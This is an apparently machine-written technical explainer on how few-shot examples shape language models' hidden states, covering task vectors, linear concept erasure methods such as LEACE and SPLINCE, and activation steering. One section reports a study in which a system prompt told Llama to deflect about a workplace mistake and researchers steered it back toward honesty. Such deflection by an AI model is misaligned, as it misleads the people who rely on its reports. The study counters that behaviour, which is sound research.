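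The theory predicts both the failure and its exceptions, which is impressive, but its proof applies only to the simplified model. Llama has nonlinear layers, which could in principle implement "switch the case" from a single vector. A simpler explanation for the failure is that a vector extracted after a lower-case dummy question may already mean "capitalise", because that is what the dummy question called for. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that naturally formed task vectors are often weak and entangled with information from the question. Whichever explanation is right, the full prompt gives the model something that one transplanted vector doesn't.

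Some of the task information may lie at tokens other than the last arrow. Dong and colleagues inserted a separate task vector at every arrow in a prompt with four examples. On the two-way tasks, Llama-13B scored 67.2% with the prompt alone, 70.4% with a vector at the last arrow only, and 72.5% with a vector at every arrow. These gains are small, and the two-way tasks remained far from easy for the model.

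The result also depends on which token the vector comes from. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* repeated the transplant in three Gemma 3 models, using vectors from different tokens of question-and-answer prompts. Vectors from the colon just before an answer worked, while those from the other formatting tokens, such as the "Q" or the line break, gave accuracy near zero on most tasks. A linear classifier could still identify the task almost perfectly from any of these tokens.

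Even if a classifier finds a rival task, such as the country task, in the hidden state of a bare prompt, that information may have no effect on the model's output, just as it had none at those formatting tokens.

The same study found tasks that a single vector did not capture. For two counting tasks, vectors from prompts with 32 examples recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy, although the models got much better at the tasks with more examples. When a prompt called for several different tasks in a row, the vector from the colon generally induced only the first. Signals for the later tasks appeared at the commas, just before the model produced those answers.

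### Vectors that no prompt produced

Yang, Cho and colleagues trained task vectors directly instead of extracting them. They added a vector at one layer while the model processed a bare question, then adjusted the vector by gradient descent to make the right answer more probable, keeping the model's weights fixed. At the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the learned vectors averaged 83.5% accuracy over seven tasks, compared with 37.8% for Hendel-style vectors and 37.3% for function vectors. The choice of layer may explain part of the gap, since extracted vectors lose most of their effect beyond a certain depth, but the learned vectors did better at every layer. Learned vectors also did slightly better than prompts with eight examples, which scored just under 80%.

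So adding a vector can specify these tasks at least as well as giving examples. But this makes the transplant experiments weaker evidence about how prompts work. The training rewarded only right answers, so the learned vectors didn't have to resemble what examples produce. They even worked at the fourth token of the prompt, with 78.4% accuracy, where extracted vectors scored under 3%. Prompts apparently don't put a usable task signal there, so a vector's ability to induce a task doesn't show that prompts work the same way.

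Some learned vectors may specify the permitted answers more than the task. The researchers trained a vector on SNLI, a dataset in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it on other tasks. It scored 46% on RTE, which is nearly the same task with the same labels, "true" and "false", and between 0% and 1.3% on the rest. They concluded that a vector transfers only as far as the labels overlap. Since SNLI and RTE share a task as well as their labels, the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. But 46% is no better than guessing between two answers, so the vector seems to have carried over little besides the labels.

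A test on film reviews supports the same conclusion. The researchers estimated how the layers after the insertion transform a learned vector, then built a substitute designed to raise the logits of both "positive" and "negative". At most layers, the substitute worked about as well as the learned vector. Raising both logits makes the model favor these two words over others, but its choice between them still depends on the review. This is enough to specify the task if every rival task uses other words, but it would not separate two tasks with the same labels, such as classifying a review's opinion of the acting and classifying its opinion of the script.

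### How the examples add up

The strongest evidence for addition comes from the vectors that prompts produce. If these vectors are signals that add, arithmetic on them should give vectors for new tasks. Todd and colleagues tested this by adding the vector for "copy the last item of the list" to the one for "give the capital of the first item" and subtracting the one for "copy the first item". The result should specify the task "give the capital of the last item". GPT-J scored 60% with this vector, versus 32% with ten examples of the task in the prompt. But the same method for the antonym of the last item scored 7%, versus 25% with examples, so task signals combine in this way only for some tasks.

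Wang and colleagues looked for the same kind of addition inside a single prompt. They computed each prompt's function vector separately, without averaging over many prompts, and tried to rebuild it from the vectors they got by hiding all but one example:

v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where v is the vector for the whole prompt, vᵢ is the vector for example i alone, and the w's are weights. They fitted one set of weights to a whole batch of prompts, so the second example had the same weight in every prompt in the batch. This makes the test harder to pass than if each prompt had its own weights.

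For Gemma-2-2B, the average cosine similarity was at least 0.925 and the average R² (the share of the variation that the sum accounts for) was at least 0.875. An attention head's output is by definition a weighted sum once the attention weights are fixed, but those weights depend on everything in the prompt. Hiding four of the five examples could therefore have changed how the heads processed the fifth, and then the separate vectors would not have added up to the vector from the full prompt.

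The controls show that the fit is real, but much of it is not specific to the prompt. When the researchers scrambled the vectors' directions, the cosine similarity fell to almost zero. When they instead paired each prompt with single-example vectors from other prompts, the similarity was still often 0.80–0.85, and R² was often 0.70–0.80. Examples of the same task evidently produce similar vectors, so any mixture of them fits roughly, though the prompt's own examples fit better. In a smaller check with 20 examples per prompt, the cosine similarity ranged from 0.85 to 0.97, and R² from 0.69 to 0.90.

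A cosine similarity of 0.925 is an angle of about 22 degrees, so the part of v perpendicular to the other vector is 38% as long as v. That part could be important. Vectors from prompts with only ambiguous examples often have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with vectors from prompts with only clear ones, so the difference between two readings may also be a small part of the vector.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the remainder matters by inserting the fitted sum into runs without examples. The sum recovered most of the accuracy that the real vector gave, and between 82% and 112% of it in the check with 20 examples. The models therefore mostly did these tasks without the remainder.

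### Choosing between examples before adding them

Summing the examples would not by itself resolve an ambiguous prompt. If most of them also fit a rival task, adding them with equal weight would produce a strong signal for that task. The result therefore depends on the weights, which come from attention.

An attention head computes three kinds of vector. The last token has a *query*, which determines what the head looks for. Each earlier token has a *key*, which the head compares with the query, and a *value*, which it copies. If each example were a single token, the head's output would be

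output = a₁·value₁ + … + aₙ·valueₙ

aᵢ = exp(query·keyᵢ) / [exp(query·key₁) + … + exp(query·keyₙ)]

leaving out a scaling factor. An example gets more weight when its key matches the query better. Because the weights sum to 1, every other example then gets less.

Wang and colleagues built five kinds of ambiguous prompt. In one, the task is translation into French, but the example "menu: menu" also fits copying. In another, the task is forming the past tense, and the clear examples' share of attention rose from 32% to 61% when the examples could attend to one another.

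The fitted weights changed in a similar way. In past-tense prompts with five examples, only the second and fourth examples were clear. When the researchers blocked attention between examples, the five weights were 0.10, 0.21, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.35, so the ambiguous last example counted most. Without the block, they were 0.21, 0.39, 0.07, 0.50 and −0.01, so the two clear examples counted most. The slightly negative last weight is probably a side effect of the regression, which can shift weight between the single-example vectors without fitting much worse because they are similar to one another. Attention weights can't be negative, so it doesn't show that the model subtracts the last example.

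To test whether the keys cause the preference for clear examples, the researchers replaced the keys of ambiguous examples with keys from clear examples in other prompts. The preference disappeared, and attention again depended mainly on position. The reverse swap had a comparable effect.

They then asked how communication between examples improves the function vector. It could change where the heads attend, through the queries and keys, or what they copy, through the values. The researchers took the queries and keys from a run either with or without communication, did the same for the values, and tested all four combinations in 180 settings with ambiguous prompts. These settings covered six models, five tasks, three prompt lengths and two orderings. The effect of communication on the queries and keys raised accuracy by at least five percentage points in 146 settings. Its effect on the values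 did so in 56, and the values helped without the queries and keys in only three of those.

On most of the ambiguous tasks, the information for this matching came from the other examples. When the researchers computed the last token's query from a prompt with examples of an unrelated task, attention moved from the clear examples to the ambiguous ones. When they changed only the word in the final question, total attention to the examples usually fell, but the split between clear and ambiguous examples changed less. The exception was a capitalisation task, where the word in the question mattered more.

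A similar pattern appears in models' outputs. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared examples that identify the task with the same number of ambiguous ones. Accuracy was higher with the identifying examples on both tasks tested, and the gap generally grew with the number of examples. Adding more ambiguous examples did not make up for the lack of clear ones.

### Is that addition or removal?

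Suppose that a clear example contributes (3, 0) to the hidden state, where the first number is the strength of the past-tense signal and the second is the strength of the copying signal. An ambiguous example contributes (1.5, 1.5). With 32% of attention on clear examples and 68% on ambiguous ones, the heads write about (2.0, 1.0). When the split changes to 61% and 39%, they write about (2.4, 0.6). The past-tense signal grows by about a fifth, and the copying signal shrinks by about 40%.

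Adding the task vector suppresses the "copy the word" interpretation without erasing it. The ambiguous examples' own hidden states are unchanged, so a later head could still read that interpretation from them.

The rival's signal fell from 1.0 to 0.6 compared with a run in which the examples can't attend to one another, but it may well have risen compared with a bare prompt, which has no examples to suggest copying. The same change in attention strengthened the past tense and weakened copying, because the weights have to sum to 1. Neither the addition hypothesis, which leaves rivals in place, nor the removal hypothesis, which leaves the intended task unchanged, describes this stage of the computation well.

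Wang and colleagues leave room for competition between tasks in later layers, and they studied only short tasks with one right answer.

Later layers may contribute to the effect of an added task vector. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors have a strong effect in the early and middle layers and much less in the late ones. They concluded that the vector triggers further nonlinear computation in subsequent layers. That computation could include removing rival interpretations. For example, a profession signal might enter at layer 9, and a head at layer 15 might respond by cancelling the country component. A researcher who added the profession vector would then see the model name a profession, and might attribute this to the added signal alone, even though it also depended on removing the country component.

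Yang, Cho and colleagues modelled the vector's effect on the final hidden state as the same linear transformation for every film review. If the vector triggered a removal that depended on each prompt's contents, its effect should vary between prompts, and a fixed transformation would miss part of it. Their model did well, which is some evidence against such a removal. But they judged it by whether the substitute vector gave accurate answers, and a substitute could pass that test even if the real vector also triggered some removal that these answers didn't require.

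The function-vector heads seem to be necessary as well as sufficient. Wang and colleagues note that in-context learning collapses when researchers erase the heads' outputs. This rules out the possibility that prompts work in an entirely different way from the transplanted vectors. But in-context learning would also collapse without these heads if they worked by triggering a filter in later layers.

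The transplant experiments mainly measured whether the model gave the right answer, which it could do whether or not the country remained in its hidden state. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to track the rival interpretation as well as the intended task. In the Curie example, the researcher would insert the profession vector, then check at each later layer whether the country can still be recovered from the last token and whether restoring it changes the answer.

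## How does removing a concept differ from adding a vector?

Adding a task vector shifts every hidden state by the same amount, whereas removing a concept shifts each state by an amount that depends on how much of the concept it contains.

Take a hidden state of two numbers, h = (3, 4), and let s = (1, 0) be the direction of a rival concept such as "country". The state contains 3 units of country. Projecting out s removes them and gives (0, 4). Reflecting the state subtracts them twice and gives (−3, 4). Adding −3s also gives (0, 4), so on this state addition and projection have the same effect. They differ on the state (1, 4), which contains only 1 unit of country:

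| Operation | Formula | h = (3, 4) | h = (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding −3s | h − 3s | (0, 4) | (−2, 4) |
| Projection | h − (s·h)s | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Reflection | h − 2(s·h)s | (−3, 4) | (−1, 4) |

Addition overshoots on (1, 4). It also leaves the two states as far apart as they were, so a probe that could distinguish them before still can if its cutoff is shifted. Reflection keeps the same gap but reverses their order. Only projection makes the two states identical, so adding a fixed vector or reflecting can suppress a concept but not erase it.

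A fixed addition can still change a model's behaviour a lot, because the later layers don't adjust their cutoffs to compensate. The bias change that hid a feature in Samanta and colleagues' small networks was one such addition.

### From repeated projection to a single map

In the toy example, the direction of the concept was given. In a real model, researchers have to find it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative nullspace projection, or INLP:

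1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the vectors.
2. Project out the directions that the classifier relies on.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common answer.

INLP repeats the projection because a new classifier can often still find the concept after one round. With word vectors from GloVe, an older technique that assigns each word one fixed vector, a linear classifier could initially separate the most male-biased words from the most female-biased ones with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of INLP, accuracy was 49.3%.

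*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) projected out a single direction, the difference between the two groups' average vectors. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as INLP's 35 rounds did, and it changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. INLP still did better on one standard test of biased word associations.

The theory behind *LEACE* explains why one projection can be enough. Recall that no linear predictor of a concept can beat a constant guess exactly when the average vector is the same for every value of the concept. The representation then *linearly guards* the concept. This holds for every convex loss, a family that includes the usual losses for training classifiers. The paper also proves an equivalent condition, which is that every feature of the vector has zero covariance with the concept. (Covariance measures how far two quantities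 rise and fall together.)

Part of the proof relies on the fact that, with a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a group is at least as large as its loss on the group's average vector. If all the groups have the same average vector, the predictor gives the same output for each average, so always guessing that output would do at least as well. For a concept that is either present or absent, the covariance is the difference between the two group averages times a positive number, so if one is zero, so is the other.

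A linear map A therefore erases the concept exactly when AΣ_XZ = 0, where Σ_XZ is the covariance between the features and the concept. Many maps satisfy this, including the useless one that sends every vector to zero. LEACE is the map that changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance they move:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

Here E[x] is the average vector. W rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, a step called whitening. P keeps only the part of the whitened vector that covaries with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula subtracts the result from x.

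LEACE's formula uses x − E[x], so it sets the concept's component to its average instead of zero. If (3, 4) and (1, 4) were the only two states, projection would turn both into (0, 4) and LEACE would turn both into (2, 4). Both methods erase the difference, but later layers are more likely to have received values near 2 than near 0.

### A worked example

Suppose that a vector has two uncorrelated features, x₁ with variance 4 and x₂ with variance 1, both with average zero. A concept, scored on some numerical scale, has a covariance of 1 with each feature. The part to remove then lies along the direction (1, 1), so an eraser can subtract some multiple of (1, 1) from each vector:

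new x = x − (c₁x₁ + c₂x₂)·(1, 1)

This cancels the covariance exactly when c₁ + c₂ = 1. The average squared change is 2(4c₁² + c₂²).

Ordinary projection, which is called orthogonal, uses c₁ = c₂ = 0.5 and has an average squared change of 2.5. The smallest possible change is 1.6, with c₁ = 0.2 and c₂ = 0.8. This is the LEACE solution:

A = [[0.8, −0.8], [−0.2, 0.2]]

Both maps prevent any linear predictor from detecting the concept, and both move vectors along (1, 1). They differ in how they estimate the amount to remove. The first feature varies more for reasons unrelated to the concept, so LEACE relies mostly on the second feature.

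Oblique projections like this one can make some vectors longer. In early experiments with LEACE, hidden states at certain layers grew until the computation failed. The researchers fixed this by blending the LEACE map with an orthogonal projection, which works because any blend of two linear erasers is also a linear eraser.

### How the eraser changes the result

Researchers often erase a concept to find out whether a model uses it. If the eraser also removes other information, they may wrongly attribute the resulting damage to the loss of the concept. *LEACE* repeats an earlier experiment on BERT, an early language model from Google, in which researchers erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions without fully erasing the concept, while LEACE removed 17. The damage to BERT's predictions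 was greatest at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE.

The paper also erases parts of speech from every layer of larger models, a procedure it calls concept scrubbing. Each layer's eraser must be fitted after the earlier layers are edited, because those edits change the later hidden states. In the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA, scrubbing with LEACE raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69, so the model seems to rely on parts of speech. But SAL, an earlier eraser that uses orthogonal projection, raised the loss to 3.24, so using SAL alone would have made this reliance look about two and a half times as large.

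The same caution applies to rival tasks. If a model answers differently after a researcher projects out the country direction, the projection may have removed information about the country or something else encoded along that direction.

### Switching one concept for another

Activation steering usually starts from a steering vector, the difference between the average hidden state with a concept and the average without it. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for standardised data, deleting a concept by projecting out this vector is a special case of LEACE. In standardised data, every feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two features are correlated.

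The LEACE formula shows why. Standardised data are already white, so W has no effect, and the average E[x] is zero. LEACE then projects out the direction that covaries with the concept, which is the direction of the steering vector (scaled to length 1 for the projection formula). Real hidden states are not standardised, so although projecting out the steering vector still erases the concept linearly, it changes the states more than necessary, as in the worked example.

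Gaintseva and colleagues extend LEACE from deleting a concept to switching it for another. One way to do this is reflection. LEACE-Switch, the version that disturbs the data least, uses the LEACE formula but subtracts twice as much, which reverses the sign of the covariance with the concept. But a reflection works in both directions, so one that turns horses into motorcycles also turns motorcycles into horses. In a test on an image generator, the motorcycle score for prompts that already asked for a motorcycle fell from 70.7 to 53.3.

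MidSteer switches in one direction only. It requires the new states to covary with the source concept exactly as the old states covaried with the target concept. For one pair of concepts, the map is

A = I + W⁺(b − a)a⁺W

where I is the map that changes nothing, and a and b are the whitened covariances of the features with the source and the target. The factor a⁺W measures how much of the source is present, and W⁺(b − a) replaces that amount with the target. Suppose that the data are standardised, the source is (1, 0) and the target is (0, 1). MidSteer then turns (3, 4) into (0, 7), replacing 3 units of the source with 3 units of the target, and leaves (0, 4) unchanged. On the image generator, it kept the motorcycle score at 70.7.

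In principle, an attention head could do something similar with tasks, weakening a rival and strengthening the intended task by the same amount.

For language models, the researchers tried to switch toxicity to helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat, an older model from Meta. They scored toxicity with a classifier, helpfulness with a reward model, and the preservation of four unrelated concepts, such as mathematics, with another language model. The table shows the results at the highest strength, 5:

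| Method | Toxicity | Helpfulness | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.371 | 0.117 | 8.46 |
| Plain steering | 0.380 | 0.029 | 3.11 |
| LEACE-Switch | 0.346 | 0.116 | 8.47 |
| MidSteer | 0.281 | 0.117 | 8.48 |

MidSteer reduced toxicity by about a quarter and preserved the unrelated concepts. But helpfulness didn't rise, so by these measures it suppressed the source concept without adding more of the target. The experiment also used strength 5, while the theoretical result that MidSteer makes the smallest possible change applies only to strength 1.

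The table also doesn't compare removal with addition. Its "plain steering" subtracts five times the component along the steering vector, leaving −4 times the original amount, whereas addition would add a fixed vector. The poor results show that such an extreme reflection does damage, but they provide little evidence about adding fixed vectors.

### Intervening only below a threshold

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed addition with operations that depend on the hidden state. The researchers collected responses from Llama-3.3-70B under pairs of system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation. In one test scenario, the model had made a mistake at work. One prompt told it to report the mistake truthfully, and the other told it to deflect. A linear classifier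 trained on the hidden states gave a direction v for honesty and a boundary m between honest and dishonest responses.

For each token, the researchers compute the projection ρ = v·h. If ρ is at or above m, they leave the state alone. If it is below, they use one of two corrections, which at standard strength are:

- **Reset:** h + (t − ρ)v, which moves the projection to a target t in the range of honest responses.
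- **Mirror:** h + 2(m − ρ)v, which moves it to the same distance on the other side of the boundary.

With v = (1, 0), m = 2 and t = 4, both methods leave (3, 4) unchanged. Reset turns (1, 4) into (4, 4), and mirroring turns it into (3, 4). Reset is a projection followed by an addition, since it removes the component along v and then adds a fixed amount along v. Unlike a full reflection, mirroring only the states below the boundary also loses information, because (1, 4) and (3, 4) both end up at (3, 4).

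With the deceptive system prompt, fixed addition and both threshold methods raised honesty to between about 62 and 77 on a 100-point scale. Coherence, a score for fluency, structure and grammar, was similar for all three, at about 87 to 89, partly because the researchers chose settings that kept it at 90% or more of its normal level.

The methods differed more clearly in longer conversations. In one test, the system prompt made the model dismissive towards distressed users, and the researchers steered it towards compassion over ten turns. All three methods restored compassion, but coherence declined with fixed addition and held up with the threshold methods. Fixed addition also produced the most repetition, and mirroring the least. In five-turn honesty conversations, coherence held up with all three methods, although fixed addition again produced the most repetition.

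Fixed addition lowered Llama's scores on three tests of general ability, while mirroring preserved them best. Reset preserved them when steering for compassion but not for honesty. Herbster and colleagues traced the honesty result to neutral text, whose tokens had projections near or below the honesty boundary. The classifier had learned only to separate honest answers from dishonest ones, so neutral text could fall on either side. Reset moved those tokens all the way to the target, whereas mirroring hardly moved the ones just below the boundary.

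These results favour operations that depend on the hidden state, but the threshold methods differ from fixed addition both in skipping some tokens and in adjusting the size of the correction for the rest. Testing a fixed vector applied only below the boundary would help show which difference matters more.

### What nonlinear predictors can recover

Two groups of hidden states can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose that, after erasure, the states for French people have a component of 1 or −1 along some direction, and those for Polish people have 3 or −3. Both averages are zero, so a linear predictor of nationality that uses this component does no better than a constant guess, but a predictor that uses only its absolute value can separate the groups perfectly.

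After Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to erase gender from word vectors, a linear classifier could predict gender only at chance, but a small neural network trained on the same vectors recovered it with 85.0% accuracy. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found the same pattern with LEACE on photographs of faces. They measured AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. On new images, linear predictors of the erased attributes averaged 0.54–0.55, and small neural networks averaged 0.86–0.90.

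This is a serious limitation inside a language model, because its later layers are nonlinear too. If a researcher linearly erases the country at a middle layer, the model might still answer "Poland". The later layers might have recovered the country from what was left, or an attention head might have copied it again from the tokens of "Marie Curie", and the answer alone doesn't show which happened.

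Some methods are also designed to block nonlinear predictors. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) trains a projection to give the vectors for each value of a concept the same distribution, not just the same average. The concept becomes steadily harder to recover as the projection keeps fewer dimensions, so stronger erasure means discarding more of the representation.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train two networks together. An encoder turns each vector x into an erased version z, and a decoder learns to rebuild x from z and the concept's label. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises any statistical dependence between z and the concept. The decoder gets the concept from the label, so z only needs to contain the rest. If the rebuilding is perfect and z is fully independent of the concept, z provably contains all the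 information in x except the concept.

The proof assumes that the concept is independent of all the other information in x. Country and native language, for example, are not independent, so if z keeps the language, it also keeps some information about the country. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that perfect erasure and perfect preservation are then incompatible, though small violations of the assumption caused only small losses in a simulation. The proof also describes an ideal outcome, which training on a finite dataset may not reach.

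*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block all nonlinear predictors without doing other damage unless researchers know in detail how the data were generated. Simai and colleagues' proof doesn't contradict this, because it depends on an assumption about how the data were generated.

### Damage to correlated concepts

Linear erasure also harms concepts that correlate with the target. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) measures this harm by erasing one concept with LEACE and recording what fraction of another concept's predictability disappears. Training a transformation to separate the two concepts before erasing one raised accuracy on the worst-served group by 21.89 points on average, and about the same amount of the erased concept remained. This is useful for building a fairer classifier but less so for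 studying a language model, because the transformation changes the representation under study.

SPLINCE, a method from Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, leaves the representation's relationship with one chosen task intact. It adds a second condition to LEACE:

AΣ_XZ = 0 and AΣ_XY = Σ_XY

Σ_XY is the covariance between the features and the task label. Among the maps that meet both conditions, SPLINCE uses the one that changes the vectors least.

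In the worked example, suppose the task's covariance with the two features is (1, 0). LEACE changes this to (0.8, −0.2). SPLINCE keeps it at (1, 0) by setting c₁ = 0 and c₂ = 1, so the second feature alone determines how much to remove. This raises the average squared change from 1.6 to 2. If the task's covariance were (1, 1), like the concept's, no map could meet both conditions, because it would have to delete and preserve the same direction.

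The researchers tested SPLINCE at the last layer of several Llama models, using sentences about people with various jobs. They wanted to remove stereotypes, such as the assumption that a plumber is male, and keep facts, such as that a waitress is female. They measured how much the odds of "he" over "she" multiplied for each one-point rise in a job's stereotype score or factual score. In Llama 2 7B, the multiplier was initially 3.59 for the stereotype score and 15.71 for the factual score. LEACE lowered them to 0.85 and 12.14, while SPLINCE lowered the first to 0.79 and raised the second to 24.27.

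Both methods brought the stereotype multiplier close to 1, which means stereotypes had almost no effect. SPLINCE also made the effect of facts much stronger than in the original model. In Llama 3 8B, however, the factual multiplier fell from 19.02 to 13.43 with SPLINCE and to 7.68 with LEACE. Preserving a covariance in the hidden state therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's behaviour stays the same.

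Holstege and colleagues also prove that SPLINCE's advantage over LEACE disappears if a linear classifier is retrained on the erased vectors without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The two methods delete the same directions, so the retrained classifier can make the same predictions from either. The choice of method matters in a language model because the weights of its later layers are fixed. But SPLINCE sometimes fails at middle layers, where task vectors tend to work best.

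### Information that depends on the task

A concept can also be linearly erased from a dataset as a whole and still be easy to read within each task class. Suppose that a dataset contains Polish and French people who are physicists or painters. Of the Polish people, 80% are physicists, compared with 20% of the French. After erasure, one component of the hidden state has these values:

| | Physicist | Painter |
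|---|---|---|
| Polish | 2 | −3 |
| French | 5 | 0 |

The average for Polish people is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−3) = 1. For French people it is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 1. The averages are equal, so no linear predictor of nationality can do better than a constant guess across the whole dataset. But among physicists, the value is always 2 for Polish people and 5 for French people.

He et al. prove that this case reflects a general constraint. The covariance between a representation and a concept has two parts, one from differences within each task class and one from differences between the classes. If the task and the concept correlate, and the representation still carries a linear signal for the task, the between-class part is not zero. Linear erasure over the whole dataset requires the total covariance to be zero, so the within-class part would have to cancel the between-class part. Erasure must therefore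 either destroy the linear task signal or leave the concept linearly readable within at least one class.

The main test used 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for it. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. After LEACE, a linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser. But on new images, predictors that also received the diagnosis could still detect a tube among images with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.870 before erasure. Linear predictors alone reached 0.606.

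LEACE also reduced the AUROC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. The conflict remains with SPLINCE, which is designed to keep the task signal and so must leave information about the tube within the classes. He and colleagues propose a variant of LEACE that equalises the averages within each diagnosis but keeps whatever information the diagnosis itself carries about the tube. With this variant, the classifier's AUROC was 0.865, and the tube was about as detectable within each diagnosis as after LEACE. On photographs of faces, the variant helped mainly when the two attributes were strongly correlated.

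These experiments used image models, but the proof applies to any set of vectors, including a language model's hidden states. *LEACE* reports a text experiment whose results fit the proof. After the researchers erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, the gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158. No linear predictor could recover gender from the erased vectors across the whole dataset, but the classifier still treated men and women in the same profession differently.

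The removal hypothesis faces the same problem when the intended task and a rival have correlated answers. If most of the physicists in a test set are Polish, a prompt can't make the country linearly unreadable both overall and within each profession while leaving the linear signal for the profession intact. Anyone who claims that few-shot examples remove the country therefore has to specify whether they mean overall or within each profession. A probe for the country that mixes physicists with painters could score at chance even if the model still distinguishes Polish physicists from French ones. To rule this out, researchers would have to test both linear and nonlinear probes within each profession, including when they remove the country with a trained low-rank filter like the one Cho and colleagues use.

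## Do examples work by removing information about other tasks?

Given only the prompt "Donald Trump, label:", a language model answers "President" when the intended label is "Male". Cho and colleagues, who presented the main case for removal at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, think the hidden state already contains the right label. They describe the state at the colon as a sum, something like human + male + president, with each part in its own subspace, and the model happens to output "President". In their account, examples such as "Joe Biden → Male" and "F. Nightingale → Female" lead the model to remove the parts that don't concern gender.

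They first train a filter that discards most of a zero-shot hidden state and makes the model answer correctly. They then measure whether examples push hidden states in the same direction when no filter is applied. Finally, they look for the attention heads responsible and switch them off.

Most of the experiments use simpler tasks than the one in the Trump prompt. Six of the nine datasets are for classification, such as labeling film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2 and MR) or sorting news stories by topic (AGNews). The six models come from the Llama and Qwen families and have between 1 and 13 billion parameters. The main results are for the smallest, Llama 3.2-1B. An answer counts as right only if the model's most probable output, out of its whole vocabulary, exactly matches the expected label. By this measure, Llama 3.2-1B averaged 1.0% on the six classification tasks with no examples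 and 71.0% with eight.

The model could have scored 1.0% even while doing the right task. The SST-2 prompts end in "sentiment:", which names the task, yet the model scored only 4.5%. It could have judged the sentiment correctly but written "good" where the researchers wanted "positive". So the examples on these datasets may help at least partly by showing the model which words to use. Near-zero scores also aren't universal, since Qwen 2.5-3B Instruct got 74.2% on MR without any examples.

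### A filter trained on the right answers

The filter consists of two matrices, W_enc and W_dec, that Cho and colleagues insert at one layer, at the last token only:

1. They run the model on a bare prompt up to that layer and take the last token's hidden state, h. In Llama 3.2-1B, h has 2,048 numbers.
2. W_enc compresses h to r numbers, and W_dec expands these back to 2,048.
3. The result replaces h, and the later layers finish the run. In those layers, the researchers stop the last token from attending to earlier tokens, so that it can't fetch back what the filter discarded.
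4. They adjust the two matrices by gradient descent to make the right label more probable, and keep the rest of the model frozen.

They trained each filter on 2,048 bare prompts and tested it on 512 others. On SST-2, even a filter with r = 2, which reduced the whole hidden state to two numbers, raised accuracy a great deal. Filters began to work at about the layer where the last token's state had become a good summary of the sentence.

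Cho and colleagues infer that the zero-shot state contains the information needed for the task but also other information that interferes with the output. The filter keeps a subspace that they call the task-verbalization subspace. The name includes "verbalization", meaning the form of the answer, because a filter trained to give "positive" and "negative" learns those words as well as the task.

Their next experiment separates the two. They took a filter trained on "positive" and "negative", changed the right answers to "A" and "B", and trained it again with one half frozen or with neither:

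| Part of the filter retrained | Accuracy with "A" and "B" |
|---|---|
| Both halves | 0.88 |
| W_dec only (the output half) | 0.84 |
| W_enc only (the input half) | 0.00 |

So W_enc seems to pick out the sentiment, and W_dec determines which words express it. If W_enc had determined the words, retraining W_dec alone should not have worked nearly as well.

### What the filter writes

This experiment also gives the best reason to doubt that the filter only removes information. Nothing in the hidden state for a film review links one sentiment to "A" and the other to "B", because the researchers chose the letters arbitrarily. The filter learned that link from labelled prompts and added it to the state.

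A projection can't do this, since it leaves what it keeps where it was. The filter is a general low-rank map, which can read one direction and write along another. Its first half also has a bias, a fixed set of numbers that it adds to the compressed state of every prompt:

filtered state = (h·W_enc + b)·W_dec = h·W_enc·W_dec + b·W_dec

The last term doesn't depend on h, so it is a fixed vector, like the task vectors that other researchers add to bare prompts.

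Suppose that r = 2, and let P and N be the directions that raise the logits of "positive" and "negative". The first compressed number is the sentiment s, which is 1 for a good review and −1 for a bad one. The second is 3 for every review, because it comes from the bias. If W_dec turns the first number into P − N and the second into P + N, then

filtered state = s·(P − N) + 3·(P + N)

The filter turns a good review's state into 4P + 2N and a bad review's into 2P + 4N. Both label words now score above the rest of the vocabulary, and the correct one scores highest. The filter discards nearly everything in the original state, but it also supplies the label words, neither of which had to be there originally.

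The trained filters may not work this way, but training would reward one that did, because it rewarded right answers however the two matrices produced them.

The experiment shows that the zero-shot state must already contain information about each review's sentiment, in a form that a linear map can read. The last token can't attend to the review after the filter is applied, so a filter whose output didn't depend on h would give the same answer every time and get about half of a balanced two-label test right. Scoring 0.88 therefore requires sentiment information from h. Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025) had also concluded, in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, that models encode each input linearly with enough information to solve the task.

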